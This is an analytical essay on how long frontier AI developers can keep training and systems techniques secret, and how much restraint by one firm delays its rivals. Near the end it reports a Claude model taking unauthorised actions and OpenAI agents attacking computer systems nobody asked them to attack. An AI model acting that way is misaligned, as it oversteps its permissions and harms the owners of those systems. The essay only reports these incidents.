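Merton cites a 1922 list by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of some 150 discoveries that two or more people made independently. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, critics attacked the list for being vague about what counts as the same discovery. The list also can't show how many discoveries only one person ever made.

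The closest historical parallel to a withheld technique is the work of the scientist Henry Cavendish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* says that many of his discoveries were unknown after his death and that other people made them again. It also quotes Merton's hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Even if the hypothesis is true, it sets no limit on how long rediscovery takes, and the difference between six months and thirty years matters a great deal to a firm that withholds a technique for safety.

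A newer method finds multiples automatically. In *Idea Twins*, Bikard (2020) looked for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite in the same brackets, which suggests that both contain the same idea. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers tend to use similar wording and appear close together in time, often back to back in one issue of a journal. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy cautions that it is hard to estimate from these data how common multiples are. The method also requires both discoverers to publish, so it would miss two firms that each kept the same discovery secret.

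### Why one open rival matters so much

A simple model shows what publication does to the lag. Suppose that n rivals are looking for a technique and that each finds it at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. One rival working alone then needs 1/r years on average. With n rivals, discoveries come n times as often, so the average time until somebody finds it is

1 ÷ (n × r) years.

If five rivals each find the technique at a rate of 0.5 per year, the first finds it after an average of 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. If that rival publishes, the others have at least a description of the technique by then. If no finder publishes, each rival has to discover it independently, which takes 24 months on average. The average times for the first through fifth rivals to find it are then 4.8, 10.8, 18.8, 30.8 and 54.8 months.

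Suppose that m of the rivals publish whatever they find and the rest stay silent. A silent rival gets the technique as soon as it or any of the m publishing rivals finds it, so its average wait is 1 ÷ ((m + 1) × r) years.

| Rivals that publish | Average wait of a silent rival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months |
| 2 | 8 months |
| 3 | 6 months |
| 4 | 4.8 months |

The first open rival cuts a silent rival's wait from 24 months to 12, and the next three together cut it by only another 7.2. If the silent rival needs six months to reimplement what it reads, its wait with one open rival is about 15 months instead of 12. A lone open rival gains nothing from publishing, because it still waits 24 months while the silent rivals read its papers. A supplier such as Nvidia can publish in place of the open rival.

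The range of 3 to 14 months for rediscovery is the time until someone first had an equivalent. Under the model, with five equally good rivals and no publication, the average rival would wait five times as long, or 15 to 70 months. Gossip and hiring shorten this wait, since a rival that learns the technique through a leak doesn't have to search for it, even if the public never learns of it.

Nobody has measured r, and 0.5 is only an example. The rate also differs between techniques. If half of a firm's secrets are easy to find, with a rate of 1 per rival per year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.1, then after a year with five rivals an easy secret has a 0.7 per cent chance of remaining secret and a hard one has a 61 per cent chance. About 99 per cent of the secrets that survive the year are therefore hard ones. This makes a secret that has lasted a year more likely than a new one to survive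 the next year. The firm can't easily tell in advance whether a new secret is a hard one or an easy one that rivals may find within months.

Rivals read the same papers and receive the same new chips at about the same time, so their discoveries aren't independent, and several may find a technique within weeks of each other. This matters most when nobody publishes, because it shortens the gap between the first finder and the slower ones.

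### What an insider learns early

Buck estimates how far ahead insiders are with a thought experiment. He imagines choosing between a job at a frontier AI company and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months later, and asks how large n must be for the two to be equally useful in making AI go well. His answer is 2.5 months, which is close to the median answer among the AI company staff he asked.

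That is less than the range for rediscovery, but Buck's figure is an average over everything relevant to safety, including how companies train their models to behave well and how capable unreleased models are. Buck and Anders consider algorithms and architecture the least important part of what insiders know. A firm could hide a better way of splitting models across chips for two years without changing the average much, because safety researchers have little use for it.

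The comparison is also between an employee, who learns only one company's secrets, and an unusually well-informed outsider. Buck can be satisfied when he hears that a technique exists, but a rival's engineers still have to build it. The estimate counts against the idea that frontier companies hold many important secrets for years, but it can't rule out a few long-lived ones in systems work.

### The gap between open and closed models

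The delay between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is much easier to measure. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January 2026, up from its estimate of about three months the previous October. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. The summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months on tests of hacking ability.

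The estimated lag depends heavily on the benchmark and the model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026, on two indexes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model first reached each open model's score.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
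|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index of mostly everyday tasks | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, best American open model on the same date | 177 days |

All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as the open model is now. The time until open models match today's best closed model can be longer. Based on the trends in July, scaling01 expected Moonshot to take about 8.6 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

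Four months falls within the ranges from the cases, but this agreement should not be treated as confirmation. Suppose a closed developer invents a way to train at half the cost. A rival collects the resulting model's answers, trains on them with its old software, and reaches the same scores four months later. The models are four months apart, but the rival still doesn't have the technique. Buck and Anders likewise say in a footnote that distillation hides how far behind the algorithms are.

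Differences in computing power can instead make the estimated lag too long. A rival with the same techniques but a tenth of the chips would produce weaker models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Part of the delay between the two models could therefore come from a shortage of chips rather than a missing technique.

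How much distillation contributes is in dispute. Anthropic says three developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model noticeably. But it concludes that distillation is probably not crucial, and that its effect would probably be hard to measure in months. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to generate its own answers.

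Interconnects also rates Chinese developers' reinforcement learning software as excellent, based on their published research. This is better evidence of the spread of systems techniques than any benchmark score, because the developers could not have obtained that software through distillation.

### Looking for secret methods in 809 models

If leading developers had large technical secrets, their models should score higher than other models trained with the same computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They collected 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. With y as the score, between 0 and 1, they fitted this equation:

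ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures whatever makes one firm's models consistently better for their compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Each effect corresponds to a compute multiplier of 10^(effect ÷ β). The estimate of β is 0.789 and the effect for the latest period is 0.692, so shared progress multiplied effective compute by 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789), or about 7.5.

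Developers differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same firm. After adjusting for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A firm's secret techniques evidently don't help all its models equally.

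Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to compute. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, training compute rose about 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. Developer effects contributed more to small, cheap models than to the largest ones.

The 80 to 90 per cent attributed to compute includes most of the benefit of better parallelism, faster kernels and low-precision arithmetic, so it is not evidence that withholding systems techniques hardly matters at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, which counts the operations a model needed, regardless of how many chips performed them or for how long. If a developer raises its utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent and trains with twice as many operations on the same chips, the improvement counts as compute. The developer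 effects mainly reflect other advantages, such as better data or a stronger model to learn from.

The estimates are also weakest for the firms that matter most here. The margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that the main regression can't distinguish them from small developers. Their compute figures come partly from outsiders' guesses, although compute remains the dominant factor when Mertens and colleagues leave those models out. The estimates also exclude reasoning models. Because each developer has one fixed effect for the whole period, the results can't show how long any advantage lasted. Still, Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, which is a reason to take the upper ends of the ranges seriously.

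### More secrecy and faster searching

In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta seemed to be retreating from open ones, while Baidu had opened its models after DeepSeek's success. Developers can release a model's weights without explaining the training software, but the most open ones have often done both. In the discovery model, a silent rival waits 8 months if two other rivals are open, 12 if one is and 24 if none are. The lag could therefore increase abruptly if a single firm such as DeepSeek stopped publishing.

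Buck and Anders expect competition to keep forcing companies to release models quickly for now. But if one company gets clearly ahead, it could hold its models back, and they suspect that gossip would mostly stop too.

AI agents have the opposite effect because they raise r. If agents tripled the rate in the example to 1.5 per year, the first of five rivals would find the technique after 1.6 months on average, and without publication each would take an average of 8 months. Capable agents are becoming more widely available. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of writing GPU kernels, according to scaling01. Agents also need very little disclosure. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's series describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used published Firefox security fixes to work out how to attack the flaws before users had received the update,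 at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A rival's agent might similarly reconstruct a faster kernel from a terse note about it.

A shorter lag in months wouldn't necessarily mean a smaller advantage. The inventor has agents too, and usually more chips to run them on, so Epoch AI thinks AI-assisted research could widen the gap between rich and poor developers. Buck and Anders point out that two months of information would be worth far more if research moved much faster. For the near future, it seems reasonable to expect reimplementing kernels to take days or weeks instead of months. There is much less reason to change the ranges for parallelism, which agents would still have to test on a cluster, or for anything that requires a new chip.

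The largest unknown is still which techniques frontier developers are holding back now. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) asked Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, a version of this question. Denain did not think that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic had seen something specific, unknown to outsiders, that should make them much more alarmed. But he found it plausible that pretraining teams could see their internal compute multipliers jump before anything showed up in a released model. The firms could narrow the uncertainty without revealing any technique that is still secret. Whenever a rival publishes a technique, a developer can check its own records for when it first used the same one. A few dozen such dates from two or three developers would be better evidence about the rediscovery lag than all the public cases together.

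## How much delay one firm's restraint buys

A rival that goes without a technique for six months usually falls less than six months behind, because new chips and other research keep raising its effective compute. The delay depends on how much the technique multiplies effective compute, how fast the rival is progressing anyway, and how long it has to wait.

### From a multiplier to a delay

Suppose that a rival's effective compute grows by a factor G every year, and that some capability appears once effective compute reaches a certain level. A technique with multiplier m makes effective compute m times as large. Without it, the rival must grow by a further factor of m to reach the same level. If that takes v years, then

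Gᵛ = m, and so v = ln m ÷ ln G.

The number v is the technique's value in years of progress. If G = 12, for example, a technique that doubles effective compute is worth 0.693 ÷ 2.485 = 0.28 years, or about 3.3 months. One that multiplies it by 1.15 is worth 0.140 ÷ 2.485 = 0.056 years, or about three weeks.

The rival gets the technique eventually, which limits the delay. Start the clock in the month when the rival would have had the technique if the firm had not held it back, and call the extra wait L. Let T be the date at which the rival would have reached the capability with the technique in hand. There are three possibilities:

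- The rival reaches the capability without the technique, v later than it otherwise would, and before the wait is over.
- The wait ends first. The rival's effective compute then jumps to where it would have been anyway. That is already enough for the capability, which therefore arrives at L, a delay of L − T.
- The capability was not due until L or later. The rival has the technique by then, so nothing slips.

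In one line, the delay is min(v, L − T) when T is less than L, and zero afterwards. Here is an illustration with G = 12, m = 2 and a wait of six months:

| Capability due at | Arrives at | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| month 1 | month 4.3 | 3.3 months |
| month 3 | month 6 | 3 months |
| month 5 | month 6 | 1 month |
| month 6 | month 6 | none |
| month 12 | month 12 | none |

By this formula, a firm worried about a capability two years away gains nothing from hiding a technique that rivals will have in six months. If rivals take longer to get the technique, the window in which capabilities arrive late is wider, but no capability is delayed by more than v. For any L in the range of 3 to 14 months that the cases suggest for rediscovery, a technique with m = 2 delays a capability by at most 3.3 months.

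The formula is too simple in at least one important way, because it assumes that the rival benefits on the day it gets the technique. A faster way of training helps only with future training, so if the rival needs a new three-month run to reach the capability, those months should count toward the delay too. The formula fits serving techniques better, since they work on models that already exist.

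The same arithmetic puts a rough value on techniques from the earlier cases. Their developers released most of them openly, so these figures show what withholding could have bought, not what it did buy:

| Technique | Compared with | Multiplier | Worth at G = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2, short texts | FlashAttention | 1.04–1.08 | 6–11 days |
| 4-bit training on GB200 | 8-bit training | 1.2 | 26 days |
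| 8-bit training on H100 | 16-bit training | 1.3–1.5 | 5½–8½ weeks |
| FlashAttention, small GPT-2 models | Megatron-LM | 1.7 | 11 weeks |
| Nvidia's combined parallelism, 384 chips | ZeRO-3 alone | 1.1 | 2 weeks |
| Nvidia's combined parallelism, 1,536 chips | ZeRO-3 alone | 3.2 | 5½ months |

The last figure is probably too high, because ZeRO-3 alone was not the best alternative. Still, the two rows on parallelism show that lacking a technique can delay a frontier rival by months and a smaller rival by only days.

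### Choosing a value for G

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) expresses effective compute as a product of yearly growth factors for investment in training compute, hardware efficiency, and progress in algorithms and data. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which covers both investment and hardware. For algorithms, a common source is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives 11.6, which the examples round to 12.

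The factor for algorithms is the doubtful one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Combining several of them with the same 4.1 gives:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor a year | G | Worth of m = 1.15 | Worth of m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms only | 1.3 | 5 | 30 days | 5.0 months |
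| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 12 | 21 days | 3.3 months |
| Amodei's guess in early 2025 | 4 | 16 | 18 days | 3.0 months |
| rumours that Davidson has heard | 10 | 41 | 14 days | 2.2 months |

G differs almost eightfold between the top and bottom rows, but v differs only a little more than twofold because it depends on the logarithm of G. An error in G therefore causes a proportionally smaller error in the estimate.

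The low figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert. It argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, improvements to the core learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018. The estimate leaves out better training data, which seems to matter more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year, but by only 1.24 a year from recipes alone. Private data and recipes could have improved faster.

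Davidson (2026) gives the high figure in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* and guesses how firms arrive at such numbers. In his hypothetical example, a firm trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations. The firm divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and reports that its algorithms became about three times as efficient.

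Part of that gain may come from the larger run, because some methods help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found this for the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By their reconstruction, that switch and the adoption of the Chinchilla laws account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that growing compute, more than the passing of time, may explain most of the algorithmic progress that others have measured.

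This does not affect the calculation of G for a rival whose training runs are still growing. In Davidson's example, effective compute measured by the 2025 methods rose from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, a factor of 10, however one divides the credit. It does matter for a rival that cannot afford larger runs, because that rival gains only from cheaper hardware, by perhaps 30 per cent a year, and from shared progress in algorithms. With Ho and colleagues' figure, its G is about 3.7, and a technique that doubles effective compute is worth 6.4 months to it instead of 3.3. Algorithms probably improve more slowly than that at a constant scale, which would make the delay longer still. Withholding a technique therefore delays a poor rival more than a rich one when the multiplier is the same for both, though techniques for large clusters have smaller multipliers for poor rivals.

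Gains from systems techniques are also easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical firm that uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40 per cent because of the extra traffic between them. Its engineers then get utilisation back to 60 per cent. Their work could be called a compute multiplier of 1.5, but the growth in training compute already includes it, so multiplying G by another 1.5 would count it twice. Withholding the fix causes the same delay however the gain is counted. A rival stuck at 40 per cent is about two months behind at G = 12.

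According to the essay, the gains from such optimisations are probably limited. Its guess is that they contributed a factor of 2.5 to a 600-fold fall, over seven years, in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. At G = 12, even a rival that lacked all seven years' worth would be 4.4 months behind. The guess is weaker evidence about a frontier run, because it concerns a small model trained on eight chips, where there is little parallelism to get wrong.

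### Faster progress in 2026

Most of these rates describe years before 2026, and there are signs that progress has since sped up. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures the error in predicting the next token. Two days later, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

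The ratio of the two slopes shows that OpenAI's pretraining sped up a great deal, but not whether it started from a normal pace or a near standstill. That is not enough to conclude that v is now a seventh of what it was. Over a short range, loss falls roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so a slope 7.1 times as steep would mean that ln G had grown 7.1-fold. If G had been 12 before, it would now be about 46 million, which is not credible. An old G of 1.4 and a new one of 12 would fit the same two slopes.

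The case for the standstill is good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress then came almost entirely from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope partly reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog, and it should flatten.

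The measure also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz reports worries that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens has distorted the scores, and the sample of code is small. Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but stresses that the loss ignores reinforcement learning. Broader capability indexes do not show the break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), which summarises a METR note of 5 December. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

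Another measurement is easier to convert into G. METR investigated Anthropic from the inside and found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The finding, which Cotra (2026) discusses in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is based on an internal version of Epoch AI's capability index and on other evidence redacted from the public report. Fogelson and colleagues cite work showing that an index of this kind rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If Anthropic's does too, doubling the index's rate of increase doubles ln G, which raises a G of 12 to 144.

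At that rate, a technique with m = 2 is worth 1.7 months instead of 3.3, and one with m = 1.15 is worth about ten days instead of three weeks. In the earlier illustration, the capability due at month 3 would slip by 1.7 months instead of 3. The same effort at secrecy would delay rivals about half as long. Nobody outside the firms knows whether rivals have sped up as much as Anthropic, so the range of 12 to 144 reflects assumptions and has no known probability.

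### Research that rivals do not get to do

Some of the delay can last after the rival gets the technique, which the analysis so far has not counted. A technique that makes training cheaper also makes experiments cheaper, so a rival without it runs fewer experiments and learns less. Getting the technique later does not make up for the experiments it didn't run.

Suppose the missing technique slows a rival's research by 5 per cent for six months. The rival permanently loses about nine days of research, which is 5 per cent of 182 days. The delay to its capabilities is shorter if its chips keep arriving on schedule. At G = 12, algorithms account for about 42 per cent of growth, measured in logarithms, so losing nine days of research delays capabilities by about four days. The delay is the full nine days only if everything else also slows by 5 per cent.

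Whether 5 per cent is a sensible figure depends on how heavily research relies on computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which experiment compute and researchers' labour matter equally, so research speed is proportional to the square root of each. A 5 per cent slowdown then corresponds to losing a multiplier of 1.11 on experiment compute. Losing a multiplier of 2 would slow research by 29 per cent. Over six months, that is 53 days of research, or roughly three weeks of overall progress, which is too much to treat as a small correction. Only a technique that doubled the speed of small experiments as well as big runs would have this effect. A better kernel or number format may help with both, but a way of splitting a model over thousands of chips does little for experiments on eight chips.

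The rival's loss may also fade rather than last for good. Ideas get harder to find as more are found, so a rival that has found fewer has easier ones left. In Tadepalli's model, the level of technology depends on all the research accumulated so far, and a fixed shortfall in research matters less as the total grows. The loss lasts longer when AI systems do much of the research, because a weaker system then slows the work on its successor.

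### Not building, using privately and publishing late

The formula gives the delay for one rival. What a firm achieves by restraint also depends on whom its choice leaves without the technique.

A firm that does not build the technique at all falls behind its own schedule by v, and stays behind until it changes its mind or gets the technique from someone else. Rivals lose only what they would have learned from it. If the firm is in the lead, it also delays the date at which anyone first reaches a capability, but by no more than its lead. Suppose it would have reached some capability two months before the next firm, and it forgoes a technique worth 3.3 months. The next firm now gets there first, two months later than the leader would have.

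A firm that uses a technique privately keeps its own schedule as fast as possible and delays only its rivals. If the firm is already ahead, new capabilities appear no later than they otherwise would, but its lead over the next firm grows by up to v while the technique stays secret. A firm that intends to use that lead for safety work may want this outcome, but it should not describe it as slowing the frontier.

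Late publication is narrower still, since it delays only those who would have waited for the paper. Suppose that outsiders need four months to reimplement a technique once they read about it, and that the firm publishes in month 10 instead of month 0. One rival would have found the technique unaided in month 6 and another in month 24:

| | With prompt publication | With publication in month 10 | Extra wait, L |
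|---|---|---|---|
| Rival that finds it in month 6 | month 4 | month 6 | 2 months |
| Rival that finds it in month 24 | month 4 | month 14 | 10 months |

L is the difference between two dates, and it can be much shorter than the rediscovery lag or the firm's period of silence. With m = 2 and G = 12, the more capable rival loses at most 2 months and the slower one at most 3.3 months. Withholding therefore has the least effect on the rivals best able to find the technique, who are also likely to be the closest competitors.

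Not building a technique slows rivals in a way that keeping it secret does not, because a firm that uses the technique privately and sells the resulting model still supplies rivals with better answers to train on. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. They have in mind regulation of all American firms. When only one firm holds back, the effect is smaller, and it lasts only while rivals can't copy equally good models from other firms.

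### One postponed run and a recurring wait

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled two forms of restraint that Anthropic announced at the end of November (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Neither involves withholding a systems technique, but the results show the same difference between a temporary setback and a continuing one.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
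|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run postponed by six weeks, research continuing | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research, kept up throughout | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| the same 14-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
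| the same 60–90-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Six weeks produces a delay of only days, while two weeks produces a delay of weeks, because the postponed run behaves like a technique withheld once, with L at six weeks. Capabilities due during those six weeks can slip. For anything due later, the loss mostly disappears, because research continues in the meantime and the run starts with better methods than it would have had. The lasting loss comes from researchers working for a while without the help of the AI model that the run would have produced. Losing two to three days out of 42 is equivalent to research running 5 to 7 per cent slower for six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

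A pause in pretraining also doesn't stop progress from other sources. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Newer ones still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models. If it does, a firm whose pretraining stopped completely for six weeks would lose about three weeks of progress, before any catching up.

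The loss from the 14-day wait persists because the wait applies to every new model. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) notes that researchers under such a rule always work with models at least 14 days old. Each new model starts helping two weeks late, which delays the model it helps to build, and that model then waits another two weeks. These delays accumulate as AI takes over more of the research, which would explain why the later milestone slips by about twice as much as the earlier one. The longer wait gives a similar pattern, though Lifland describes its figures as medians of wide distributions.

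A firm can make secrecy a standing policy in the same way. Suppose, again as an illustration, that every three months it finds a technique with a multiplier of 1.15, and that each one reaches rivals six months late. Withholding a single technique delays a rival by at most three weeks, and by nothing after month six. Under the standing policy, the rival always lacks the latest two techniques, a combined factor of 1.32. At G = 12, this keeps it about six weeks behind where it would have been, whether a capability is due next month or in two years. Six weeks is probably a slight overestimate, because multipliers often combine to less than their product. The delay also lasts only while the firm keeps finding techniques that nobody else finds within six months.

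Even a standing policy of secrecy produces less delay than cutting the resources used to develop new techniques. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping research on capabilities at 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. In their example of a company without a cap, such research uses 64 per cent. The cap would slow the search for every technique, but it is a proposal for the whole industry. A firm that adopted it alone would slow its own research by as much, but would delay the first appearance of a capability by no more than its lead over its rivals.

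## Restraint in practice and the arguments over it

Firms have restrained themselves mostly by delaying publication of papers and, in 2026, by pausing training. No documented case involves systems techniques alone, though several include them along with other work. Motives are often mixed, because keeping methods secret for safety also keeps them from competitors.

### Late papers and closed research

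Cottier estimates, with low confidence, that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper seven months after it finished training the model, four months later than necessary. OpenAI seems to have delayed partly for safety reasons, to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence. DeepMind published the Gopher paper 12 months after training ended, about nine months later than necessary, and Cottier suspects it had the same motive. Geoffrey Irving told him that DeepMind kept Gopher's code, data and weights private to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further".

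Both delays held back systems work only incidentally, because the papers' descriptions of the training setup came out late with everything else. Neither firm released its training software. If Cottier's figure of seven months is right, free software that combined three kinds of parallelism arrived about 10½ months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 with its own.

OpenAI probably took little risk of losing priority, because no other group seems to have been close to an equivalent. Cottier thinks OpenAI may even have published sooner than it needed to, though he isn't confident. DeepMind had less to protect by delaying Gopher. GPT-3 had already shown what such models could do, and the Korean company Naver announced a comparable model while DeepMind was still waiting to publish.

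Anthropic has had the policy that most clearly covers systems techniques. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) classes research that makes language models more efficient as capabilities work, which the company generally does not publish because it does not want to speed up AI progress. The stated motive is safety, though any company that sells a model also has a commercial reason to withhold such work. Anthropic can still use the unpublished techniques itself, so the policy slows only its rivals. The company went further with its first Claude model, which it trained in spring 2022, used for safety research, and did not release until the public state of the art had come closer.

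Google DeepMind's restrictions were commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, along with a stricter internal review. A DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The reports don't mention systems work, but a rule meant to protect commercially valuable techniques would presumably cover it.

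A firm that keeps its research secret may lose staff. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that researchers want to show their skill to future employers, so firms that allow publication find it easier to hire the best. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from the company Zeki Data that fit this. In 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. The rules can't be the main cause, because a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, whose stated policy was at least as closed. Staff also mentioned cash offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go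 public.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned its pretraining researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its usual work.

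That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI capabilities without halting it. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

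The measures of November 2026 came closer to withholding. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists them:

- a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of the next model
- the transfer of more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards
- a pause in the general release of new frontier models until the filters against misuse improve
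- a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with capabilities research

Amodei gives safety as the motive and says that no incident prompted the delay. None of the measures is specifically about systems techniques. The transfer of staff affects these techniques most, because pretraining and inference teams do much of a developer's systems work, and engineers who move to security stop doing that work. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time.

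A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the public pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it. Outsiders can't settle this, but a normal training cycle would explain the pause more easily than the transfer of staff. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

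### Small delays that add up

Few firms would go to much trouble to delay a rival by the three weeks that withholding one small technique can achieve. Supporters of restraint can answer that a firm finds many such techniques. Under the standing policy of the previous section, with a multiplier of 1.15 every three months and G = 12, the techniques account for 4 × ln 1.15 ÷ ln 12, or 22.5 per cent, of the rival's normal growth. The rival then stays behind by 22.5 per cent of the extra wait, L:

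| Extra wait for each technique | Techniques the rival lacks | How far behind it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 weeks |
| 12 months | 4 | 12 weeks |
| 24 months | 8 | 23 weeks |

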